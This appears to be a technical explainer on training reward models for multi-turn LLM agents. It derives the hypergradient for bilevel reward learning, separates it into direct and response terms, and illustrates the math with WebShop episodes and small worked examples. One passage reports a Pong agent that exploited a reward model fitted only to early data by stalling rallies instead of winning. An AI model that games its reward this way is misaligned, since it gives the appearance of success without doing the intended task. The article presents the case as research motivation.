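# Why reward models for multi-turn agents get an incomplete gradient when their effect on the agent's trajectories is ignored

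## How the reward model, the policy and the trajectories depend on one another

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for the result, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Many tasks have no such score, because nobody can write a formula for how helpful a conversation is or how well a trip is planned. For those tasks, developers often train a separate model, the reward model, to predict which behaviour a judge would prefer, and use its output as the reward.

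With multi-turn agents, training the reward model becomes circular. A large language model (LLM) that searches the web or calls software tools may act dozens of times before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and each action changes what it sees next. Developers fit the reward model to records of these episodes, but the agent produced those records after training on an earlier version of the same reward model.

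### A shopping agent, turn by turn

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. An agent reads an instruction and either types a search query or clicks a button on the current page. Clicking "Buy" ends the episode.

*ReAct* (2022), a paper on prompting language models to reason between actions, contains two episodes in which an agent is told to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. Both episodes start with the same search. In one, the agent opens a strawberry-banana fruit crisp at $85 and buys it. In the other, it opens banana crisps at $12.99, selects the apple cinnamon flavour and the pack of 16, and buys them.

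Each of these records is a *trajectory*: everything the agent observed and did, from the instruction to the last click. In the notation of Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, it is

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_T, a_T),$$

where $o_0$ is the task, $a_t$ is the agent's action at turn $t$, and $o_{t+1}$ is what the environment returns. An LLM writes each action in small pieces of text (tokens), but the shop receives only the finished action, so a whole query or click counts as one action here.

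The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given the history so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$. It is a probability distribution, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, which for an LLM agent are the weights of the network. The probability of a whole trajectory is then a product:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho(o_0)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

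Here $\rho$ is how often each task occurs and $P$ describes how the environment responds. Neither depends on $\theta$. WebShop's pages respond deterministically, so every $P$ is 0 or 1, and for a fixed instruction, the probability of any possible trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities. Suppose the policy types the query above with probability 0.5, opens the $12.99 item with probability 0.4, and then sets both options and buys with probability 0.9. The good trajectory then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. If training raises the probability of opening that item to 0.8, the good trajectory becomes twice as common, even though the shop hasn't changed.

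The policy also determines what the agent sees. When Yao and colleagues entered the raw instruction into the shop's search engine, the intended product appeared on the first page of results nearly a third of the time, and more than half the time it was not among the 50 results. An agent that has learned to rephrase its queries will therefore visit different pages from one that has not, and its trajectories will contain different products to compare and different possible mistakes.

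The *reward model* is a learned function $r_\phi(\tau)$ that assigns a number to a trajectory, with parameters $\phi$ separate from the policy's parameters $\theta$. Some reward models score each step, and the trajectory's score is the sum. WebShop doesn't need a reward model because a program scores each purchase between 0 and 1 by comparing the item with the requested type, attributes, options and price. Suppose, though, that WebShop had no such program, and people could only pick the better of two episodes.

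### Fitting the reward model to comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots on human judgments. People watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and indicated which they preferred. The paper used comparisons instead of numerical ratings because people gave comparisons more consistently.

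To turn comparisons into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference in scores:

$$P_\phi(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(\tau_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(\tau_1)} + e^{r_\phi(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(\tau_1) - r_\phi(\tau_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the odds of one beating the other. If the judge preferred $\tau^+$ to $\tau^-$, the loss on that pair is

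$$\ell_\phi(\tau^+, \tau^-) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(\tau^+) - r_\phi(\tau^-)\big),$$

and fitting the reward model means adjusting $\phi$ to make the average loss small. Take the $12.99 purchase as $\tau^+$ and the $85 one as $\tau^-$. A reward model that scores them equally incurs a loss of 0.69. If it puts the good purchase two points ahead the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts it two points behind the loss is 2.13. The loss therefore pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round.

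Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only differences between scores count. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves a slightly stronger result for a language model answering prompts: two rewards that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy.

### Training the policy on the reward model

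Once the reward model exists, training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average score, $\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, r_\phi(\tau)$. A given trajectory receives the same score whichever policy produced it, so $\theta$ affects the average only through how often each trajectory occurs. The derivative is therefore $\sum_\tau r_\phi(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$. In this form, we can't estimate it by running the agent and averaging, because the sum no longer weights trajectories by their probability.

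The remedy, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, take as the starting point for today's LLM training methods, is the identity $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. Substituting it gives, for any function $f$ of the trajectory,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[f(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[f(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

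This is the *score-function rule*. (Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ the "score", which is unrelated to the scores a reward model assigns.) To apply it, we run the agent, find the small change in $\theta$ that would have made each trajectory more likely, weight that change by $f$, and average the results. The logarithm turns the long product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the derivative because they do not contain $\theta$, leaving $\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$. So the calculation doesn't require knowing how the shop's search engine works, and $f$ need not be differentiable.

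The rule is easy to check in a one-click version of the shop, where the policy buys the right item with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ and the wrong one otherwise. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$, and that of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p$. If $f$ is 1 for the right item and 0 for the wrong one, the rule gives $p(1-p)$, which is the derivative of $p$. If $f$ is 1 for both, the rule gives zero, which is correct because the average of $f$ is then 1 whatever $p$ is. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives the more general result that the derivative is the covariance between $f$ and the statistical score. Subtracting a constant from $f$ therefore does not change the estimate's expected value, and practitioners do this because a well-chosen constant makes the estimate less noisy.

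The rule can fail when a change in $\theta$ makes possible an outcome that previously had probability zero. For example, if a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$, the derivative of its mean is $1/2$, but the rule gives $-1/2$. LLM policies avoid this problem because they ordinarily assign every token a nonzero probability.

Sometimes one parameter affects both how often trajectories occur and the quantity being averaged. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the rule for that case, and it has two terms:

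$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[f_\theta(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[f_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The term with $\nabla_\theta f_\theta$ accounts for how the quantity being averaged changes on a fixed set of trajectories. The other term accounts for how the probability of each trajectory changes.

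Pushing the average reward as high as it will go is risky, because a reward model is reliable only on behaviour resembling the data behind it. The usual safeguard is a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For a single choice $y$ in a situation $x$, the objective that Rafailov and colleagues describe is

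$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over choices drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution:

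$$\pi^*_\phi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\phi(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z_\phi(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a compact version. Rearranging the objective turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\phi) + \beta \log Z_\phi(x)$. The term $\beta \log Z_\phi(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*_\phi$. So the optimum exists and is unique.

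The optimal policy can react strongly to the reward, especially when $\beta$ is small. If the reference policy buys the right item 20% of the time and the reward model scores that item one point above the wrong one, the optimal policy buys the right item 22% of the time with $\beta = 10$, 40% with $\beta = 1$ and 93% with $\beta = 0.25$. If $\beta$ stays at 1 but the gap between the two scores grows from one point to 1.5, the share of right purchases rises from 40% to 53%.

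The formula applies to a single choice with nothing random after it. It needs to be modified for several turns in an unpredictable environment, because a policy can change the probabilities of its own actions but not of the environment's replies to them. Some agent methods also don't include the penalty.

### The loop

Christiano and colleagues started with a random policy and ran three processes side by side in a loop. The policy acted in the environment and trained on the current reward model's scores. A human compared pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories. The reward model trained on all the comparisons gathered so far, and its new parameters went back to the policy. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed.

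Agent developers still use this loop, often with an automatic judge in the human's place. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to WebShop. At each training step, a checker sorts new episodes into better and worse, and a step-level reward model learns from the pairs. The policy then trains on a combination of the checker's outcome rewards and the learned step rewards, in this case without a KL penalty. *TrajEvolve* (2026), tested on WebShop and a text-based household environment, similarly alternates between training the policy and training a discriminator on credit labels from each iteration's trajectories.

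The alternative is to fit the reward model once, before reinforcement learning begins. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues review, an initial language model produces pairs of answers, people label them, and the reward model learns from the labelled pairs. This dataset does not change when the policy does.

Christiano and colleagues compared the two arrangements by running their system with comparisons from the start of training only, and it did poorly. In Pong, the table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so rallies went on indefinitely. They attribute this to the policy reaching situations that the early data did not cover, where the reward model captured only part of the true goal. The evidence is modest, with a handful of runs per task and a program supplying the labels, but the mechanism is plausible and is the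 main practical reason for refitting.

### Two nested problems

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, describe the loop as one optimisation problem inside another. The *inner problem* is to train the policy to do well under the current reward model. With the KL penalty included, and with $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$ measuring the drift over whole trajectories, its solution is

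$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[r_\phi(\tau)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The policy with these parameters is the *best-response policy*. The notation $\theta^*(\phi)$ requires that there be only one solution, which Chakraborty and colleagues explicitly assume.

The *outer objective* is the loss by which the reward model itself is judged, written as a function of $\phi$ alone. For a reward model that learns from comparisons it is the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of trajectories from the best-response policy:

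$$\Phi(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1, \tau_2 \sim p_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\big[\ell_\phi(\tau^+, \tau^-)\big],$$

where the judge decides which of $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ is $\tau^+$. Minimising $\Phi$ is a *bilevel problem*, because evaluating $\Phi$ even once requires a solution to the inner problem.

Hardly anyone solves it in that form. Practical systems make *alternating updates*, in which they hold the reward model fixed and improve the policy, then hold the policy fixed and refit the reward model, and repeat. They seldom train the policy to its optimum before refitting, and some, like the 2017 system, keep old comparisons in the data along with new ones. Both shortcuts depart from the definition of $\Phi$. But even if the policy reached its best response before every refit and every comparison in the dataset were fresh, the refitting step would still differentiate the average loss on trajectories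 already collected, whereas $\Phi$ is the average loss on whatever trajectories the best response to $\phi$ produces. The derivative used in refitting therefore leaves out how a change in $\phi$ changes the trajectories through the policy's best response.

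## The part of the reward gradient that is left out

The chain rule separates the part of the outer objective's gradient that refitting computes from the part that it leaves out.

### Splitting the gradient in two

It helps to let the reward model and the policy vary separately at first. Let

$$f(\phi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\tau_2\sim p_\theta}\big[L_\phi(\tau_1,\tau_2)\big]$$

be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\phi$ on pairs of trajectories from a policy with parameters $\theta$. Here $L_\phi$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair, averaged over the judge's possible verdicts. The outer objective is the value of $f$ when the policy is the best response to the reward model:

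$$\Phi(\phi) = f\big(\phi, \theta^*(\phi)\big).$$

Since $\phi$ appears in two places, the derivative has two terms:

$$\nabla\Phi(\phi) = \underbrace{\nabla_\phi f(\phi,\theta^*)}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{J(\phi)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f(\phi,\theta^*)}_{\text{response term}}, \qquad J(\phi) = \frac{\partial \theta^*(\phi)}{\partial \phi}.$$

The *full gradient*, which the optimisation literature calls the hypergradient, is the sum of a direct term and a response term. The *direct term* is the derivative of the loss with respect to the reward parameters, with the policy, and therefore the trajectories, held fixed. The *response term* accounts for the policy's response to the reward model. Its factor $\nabla_\theta f$ gives the change in loss as the policy changes with the reward model held fixed. The *response Jacobian* $J$ has a row for each policy parameter and a column for each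 reward parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that parameter of the best-response policy changes with that reward parameter.

The chain rule applies only if the best response is well defined and changes smoothly with $\phi$. Without a KL penalty, this can fail even with only two actions, because the best response always takes the higher-scoring action and so jumps when their scores cross. The condition is also hard to meet for neural policies. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, construct a policy class with smooth, strictly positive action probabilities in which training can still stop at a suboptimal point. They therefore restrict the policy to a region around the reference policy and prove that, under their conditions and with a strong enough KL penalty, the region contains exactly one best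 response, which varies smoothly with the reward.

### The same gradient in terms of trajectories

The two-term rule of Schulman and colleagues turns this into something that we can, in principle, estimate from episodes. With both trajectories drawn from the best-response policy,

$$\nabla\Phi(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi L_\phi(\tau_1,\tau_2)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[L_\phi(\tau_1,\tau_2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{t} \nabla_\phi \log \pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}\big(a^i_t \mid h^i_t\big)\Big].$$

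The sum runs over every turn of both trajectories. The policy's parameters are $\theta$, but the derivatives are with respect to $\phi$ because $\theta^*$ depends on $\phi$. The Jacobian $J$ enters this version through the chain rule, which gives $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_{\theta^*(\phi)} = J^\top \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ at $\theta = \theta^*$.

The environment's probabilities drop out, as they did for the ordinary policy gradient, and so do the judge's. Chakraborty and colleagues write the probability of a labelled pair as the judge's probability of the verdict times the probabilities of the two trajectories, and only the trajectory probabilities depend on $\phi$. This assumes that the judge's standards do not change with the reward model. If the reward model also supplied the labels, the gradient would have another term. The judge need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, and Gaur and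 colleagues explicitly do not assume that it does.

The direct term measures how much better a slightly different reward model would do on the pairs already in hand. For one pair with verdict $\tau^+$ over $\tau^-$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi \ell_\phi = -\big(1-P_\phi(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau^+) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau^-)\big).$$

A gradient descent step raises the preferred sample's score relative to the rejected sample's, in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong preference. This step can be computed without knowing how the policy learns.

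The response term measures how the loss would change if the retrained agent produced different pairs. It multiplies each pair's loss by the change in $\phi$ that would make the agent produce that pair more often. Gradient descent moves $\phi$ in the opposite direction, so pairs with a high loss become rarer. Here "high" means above average, because subtracting a constant from every pair's loss doesn't change the term's expected value.

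Suppose that in the two shopping episodes, the reward model wrongly prefers the $85 fruit crisp to the $12.99 banana crisps. Following the direct term corrects the ranking, while following the response term changes the scores in whatever way makes the retrained agent less likely to produce such a pair. The agent might buy the fruit crisp less often, or it might type a different query that returns neither product.

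### Two actions, worked in full

In a small example that can be solved exactly, an agent chooses once between actions A and B. The correct label is 1 for A and −1 for B. The reward model has a single parameter, $\phi$. It scores A as $\phi$ and B as 0, so it can match A's label but never B's. The reference policy takes each action half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The loss is the squared difference between score and label, averaged over the actions the policy takes. This loss is simpler than a comparison loss, and its gradient splits in the same way.

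By the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, the best response takes A with probability

$$\frac{\tfrac12 e^{\phi}}{\tfrac12 e^{\phi} + \tfrac12} = \sigma(\phi).$$

The squared error is $(\phi-1)^2$ on A and always 1 on B, so

$$\Phi(\phi) = \sigma(\phi)\,(\phi-1)^2 + \big(1-\sigma(\phi)\big).$$

Let the policy's parameter $\theta$ be the log-odds of taking A. Then $f(\phi,\theta) = \sigma(\theta)(\phi-1)^2 + 1 - \sigma(\theta)$, the best response is $\theta^*(\phi) = \phi$, and the Jacobian is just the number 1. The two terms are

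$$\text{direct} = 2\,\sigma(\phi)\,(\phi-1), \qquad \text{response} = \sigma(\phi)\big(1-\sigma(\phi)\big)\big[(\phi-1)^2 - 1\big].$$

| $\phi$ | Probability of A | Loss | Direct term | Response term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.000 | −1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.533 | −0.622 | −0.176 | −0.799 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.000 | −0.197 | −0.197 |
| 1.121 | 0.754 | 0.257 | 0.183 | −0.183 | 0.000 |
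| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.387 | 0.818 | −0.112 | 0.706 |

Alternating updates set $\phi$ to 1 at the first refit and leave it there. With the policy held fixed, the loss on B is constant, so the best choice is to score A correctly, whatever the probability of A.

The full gradient at that point is −0.197, all of it from the response term. The trajectory form gives the same number. Action A has probability 0.731 and zero loss, so it contributes nothing. Action B has probability 0.269, a loss of 1, and a log-probability whose derivative in $\phi$ is −0.731, and the product of these three numbers is −0.197. Raising $\phi$ a little further would reduce the expected loss because the retrained agent would less often choose B, the only action with nonzero loss.

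Following the full gradient leads to $\phi \approx 1.12$, where the loss is about 0.257 instead of 0.269. The policy now takes B 24.6% of the time, down from 26.9%, which lowers the loss by 0.023, but A now has a score of 1.12 when its label is 1, which raises it by 0.011.

So the loss fell while the score of A became less accurate, and the score of B, which was already wrong, stayed exactly as wrong as before. On a test set with equal numbers of A and B, the mean squared error would have risen from 0.500 to 0.507. The improvement came entirely from the change in the policy's behaviour. (In this case the change also brought the gap between the two scores nearer to the labels' gap of 2, so a lower loss obtained this way is not necessarily a bad thing.)

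A much larger experiment also shows that a reward model's preference accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the trained agent performs. In *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) compared their full-gradient method with the alternating system of Christiano and colleagues on Atari games and simulated robots. The alternating system's reward model predicted about 85% of preferences correctly. The full-gradient method's reward model predicted about 54% correctly, where chance is 50%, yet the agents trained with it earned returns comparable to those of an agent trained on the true reward. The comparison does not isolate the response term, because the alternating system also takes several reward steps per round, while the full-gradient method takes one.

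### Where alternating updates settle

The value $\phi = 1$ is a *stable point*, meaning that refitting the reward on data from its own policy leaves it unchanged. The term comes from *performative prediction*, the study of models whose use changes the data used to evaluate them. For example, a bank that forecasts default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines the stable point, distinguishes it from the optimum, which is the model with the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, and shows that neither implies the other.

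"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature $X$ is 1 or −1, and a model with parameter $\theta$ forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the forecast's influence. Under squared loss, the stable value of $\theta$ is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal value is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

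With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $X = 1$, the stable model forecasts heads at 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts heads at 83.3%, but heads comes up only 76.7% of the time. Its forecast is off by nearly seven percentage points, yet its loss is 0.183, lower than the stable model's 0.188. This is because an exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. The two-action example works the same way, so its result does not depend on the restriction that B's score is fixed at 0.

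*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies these definitions to reward models that developers refit over several rounds. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a policy on a reward model fitted to human judgments. In this paper, the data are the prompts and responses of a policy optimised for the current reward model. If that reward model is stable, another round of refitting leaves it unchanged.

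The optimum has the lowest loss of all models when each is measured on the data it brings about, so its loss can never exceed that of a stable point. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason why people still settle for stability. To check that a model is stable, you only have to refit it on its own data and see whether it changes, whereas checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that other model would bring about.

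The difference can be large. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derived the two-term gradient for any model whose data depend on it, and noted that the usual method, repeated gradient descent on fresh data, estimates only the direct term. In their example, the loss on a data point $z$ is $z\theta$, and the data have mean $a_1\theta + a_0$ once the model is in use. The expected loss is therefore $a_1\theta^2 + a_0\theta$, with its minimum at $-a_0/(2a_1)$. The direct term is $a_1\theta + a_0$, so descent on it stops at $-a_0/a_1$, twice as far from zero as the minimum. With $a_1 = 2$ and $a_0 = 1$, the loss is −0.125 at the minimum and 0 where this descent stops, which is no better than the loss at $\theta = 0$.

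In the same example, fully refitting the model each time doesn't even reach the stable point. With these values of $a_0$ and $a_1$, and $\theta$ limited to the range from −1 to 1, refitting makes $\theta$ jump back and forth between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges quickly if the loss is smooth and curved enough in every direction, and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data.

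Reward models may well violate these conditions. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* notes that a small change in the reward can produce a large change in the optimal policy. Also, if a model can add the same constant to all its scores, the Bradley-Terry loss is flat in that direction. The standard guarantee does not cover alternating updates, though they may still converge in practice.

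### Stale data, a missing derivative and an imprecise estimate

Papers on reward learning often use "distribution shift" for any mismatch between the policy and the reward model's training data. The term covers at least two problems, and fixing one may not help with the other.

*Stale data* come from an older policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses reward models that are fitted only once, to the initial language model's responses. Unless a reward model can represent the judge's preferences exactly, its best parameters depend on which responses it has to score. So even with unlimited data, the best fit to the initial model's responses generally differs from the best fit to the current policy's responses.

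New responses from the current policy, with new labels, remove this error. Ackermann and colleagues use a cheaper remedy, *importance weighting*, which keeps the old comparisons but counts each one according to how much more or less often the current policy would produce it:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

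If the old policy bought the right item 20% of the time and the new one does so 40% of the time, a comparison of a right purchase with a wrong one gets a weight of 1.5, and a comparison of two wrong purchases gets a weight of 0.56. These weights change whenever the policy does, but updating them every time would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model only at intervals. Their method beat both standard RLHF and direct preference optimisation on a summarisation task and a chatbot task without any new labels, so correcting for stale data is useful in itself.

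Neither fresh data nor importance weights supply the missing derivative. The weights $w$ make the old data represent the current policy's data, but the refit then holds them constant, which removes the response term. If we let $w$ depend on $\phi$ through the best response and differentiated it along with the loss, that term would reappear, because the derivative of $w$ is $w$ times the sum of $\nabla_\phi \log \pi$ over both responses.

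In the two-action example, stale data cause no error, since every dataset that contains A leads to $\phi = 1$. The whole gap between 1 and 1.12 comes from the missing derivative. Both errors appear in a variant where the reward model scores B as $\phi/2$ instead of 0, because one parameter then determines both scores.

| How $\phi$ is found | $\phi$ | Loss on its own policy's data |
|---|---|---|
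| One fit to the reference policy's data | 0.40 | 0.846 |
| Repeated fits, always to fresh data | 0.51 | 0.822 |
| Descent on the full gradient | 0.70 | 0.806 |

Collecting fresh data raises $\phi$ from 0.40 to 0.51, and collecting more will not raise it further. The remaining increase, from 0.51 to 0.70, comes only from the response term.

An *imprecise estimate* is a separate problem that affects even methods that follow the full gradient. One cause is sampling. In the original example at $\phi = 1$, the true response term is −0.197. An estimate of it from 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.032, which falls to 0.003 with 10,000 episodes. Leaving the term out gives an error of 0.197 however many episodes there are.

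The other cause is that the formula requires the best-response policy, which solves the inner problem exactly, but real training stops after some number of steps. Chakraborty and colleagues bound this error. Under their assumptions, the squared distance from the best response shrinks geometrically with the number of policy updates, and the resulting mismatch in trajectories is at most proportional to that distance times the length of the episode. They assume exact derivatives, so the bound does not cover sampling noise. More computation reduces both kinds of imprecision, but alternating updates omit the response term even when every policy is optimal and every expectation is exact.

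### The charge against RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues were the first to make this argument against RLHF. They write that the refitting step "completely ignores" the fact that the data depend on the policy, and they argue that this leads to an incorrect objective for the reward model and a misaligned policy. They then derive the gradient for preference pairs and label its two parts. Ordinary refitting includes only the direct part.

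The mathematics is right, but the paper slightly overstates what the usual formulation leaves out. As the paper describes it, RLHF collects judgments on the trained policy's trajectories. At least in a system that refreshes this data every round, only the derivative of the policy is missing, whereas the paper claims that the expectation over the current policy's trajectories is missing too. The claim that the omission also harms the resulting agents is empirical, and the paper supports it with experiments on simulated robots.

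*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism for language models, saying that existing online methods suffer from distribution shift and produce "biased alignment". An estimator is biased if its average over many samples differs from its target, so whether an update is biased depends on what it is meant to estimate. When the reward model is refit on fresh trajectories from the best-response policy, the average update equals the direct term. As an estimate of the full gradient, it therefore has a bias of minus the response term. In the two-action example at $\phi = 1$, refitting gives a gradient of 0, while the full gradient is −0.197.

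Whether the omission is a mistake depends on what the developer wants from the reward model. A developer who wants the most accurate scores for whatever the current policy does is looking for a stable point, and the direct term is the correct gradient for finding it. The omission is a mistake for anyone who claims to be minimising $\Phi$, which Chakraborty and colleagues assume RLHF should do.

Later work has kept the decomposition. Yang and colleagues compare the 2017 system's reward update with their own, and the gradients differ only by the added response term. Gaur and colleagues start by observing that changing a reward changes both the policy that responds to it and the trajectories used to evaluate it. Their outer loss is an average over tuples of trajectories from the trained policy. Its gradient has the same two terms as above, the derivative with respect to the reward parameters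 plus the transposed response Jacobian times the derivative with respect to the policy parameters. They call the added term a correction for policy adaptation. It applies to the local best response they single out near the reference policy, and that response need not be the best policy overall.

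## When alternating updates already follow the full gradient

The response term is the product $J^\top \nabla_\theta f$, so it is zero whenever small changes in the policy at the best response leave the outer loss unchanged to first order, no matter how strongly the policy depends on the reward. Several common reward-learning methods have this property, so their direct term is the full gradient.

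### Fitting to a fixed dataset

When developers fit the reward model only once, before reinforcement learning starts, the loss contains $\phi$ but not $\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta f$ is zero for every policy. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derive this case in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*. They start with a bilevel problem whose outer objective combines fit to demonstrations with fit to preferences. If the demonstrations get zero weight, they describe the two levels as "completely decomposable", meaning that a developer can fit the reward first and then train the policy, as in ordinary RLHF.

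The reward may still be wrong on the trajectories the policy later produces, as in the Pong runs that used only early comparisons. The full gradient of the fixed loss can't correct this, because those trajectories don't appear in the loss.

### A game over one function

Suppose instead that the reward model minimises exactly the quantity that the policy maximises, as in a zero-sum game. Chen, Sun and Yin (2021), in *Tighter Analysis of Alternating Stochastic Gradient Method for Stochastic Nested Problems*, treat this as a special case of bilevel optimisation. The outer objective becomes

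$$\Phi(\phi) = \max_\theta f(\phi,\theta).$$

A smooth function has zero gradient at an interior maximum, so $\nabla_\theta f = 0$ at the best response. The product of the Jacobian $J$ and this gradient is therefore zero, even if $J$ is large.

This is the main idea of *Danskin's theorem*, which economists call the envelope theorem. The derivative of the best achievable value with respect to a parameter can be found by holding the best choice fixed and differentiating only the parameter's explicit effect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the example $V(x) = \max_a (xa - \tfrac12 a^2)$, where the best choice is $a = x$. At $x = 2$ the value is 2. If $x$ rises to 2.1 and $a$ stays at 2, the value is 2.2, and re-optimizing $a$ adds only 0.005. If $x$ rises by 0.01 instead, re-optimizing adds 0.00005. This extra gain shrinks with the square of the change in $x$,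 so it contributes nothing to the derivative.

The theorem makes weaker assumptions than the chain rule because it doesn't require the best response to vary smoothly. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states it for a compact (roughly, closed and bounded) set of inner choices and a continuous $f$ whose derivative in the outer parameter is also continuous. The value can have a kink where several choices tie for best, but not where the best response is unique. For example, the larger of $\phi$ and $-\phi$ has slope −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right.

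The response term also vanishes if the outer objective is any multiple of the inner one plus a function of $\phi$ alone, so the two need not be exact opposites. This matters for imitation learning, where part of the loss concerns only the expert.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), train an agent from an expert's trajectories without any given reward. A second network, the discriminator $D$, estimates the probability that an action in a given state came from the agent and not from the expert. The discriminator is trained to maximise, and the policy to minimise,

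$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

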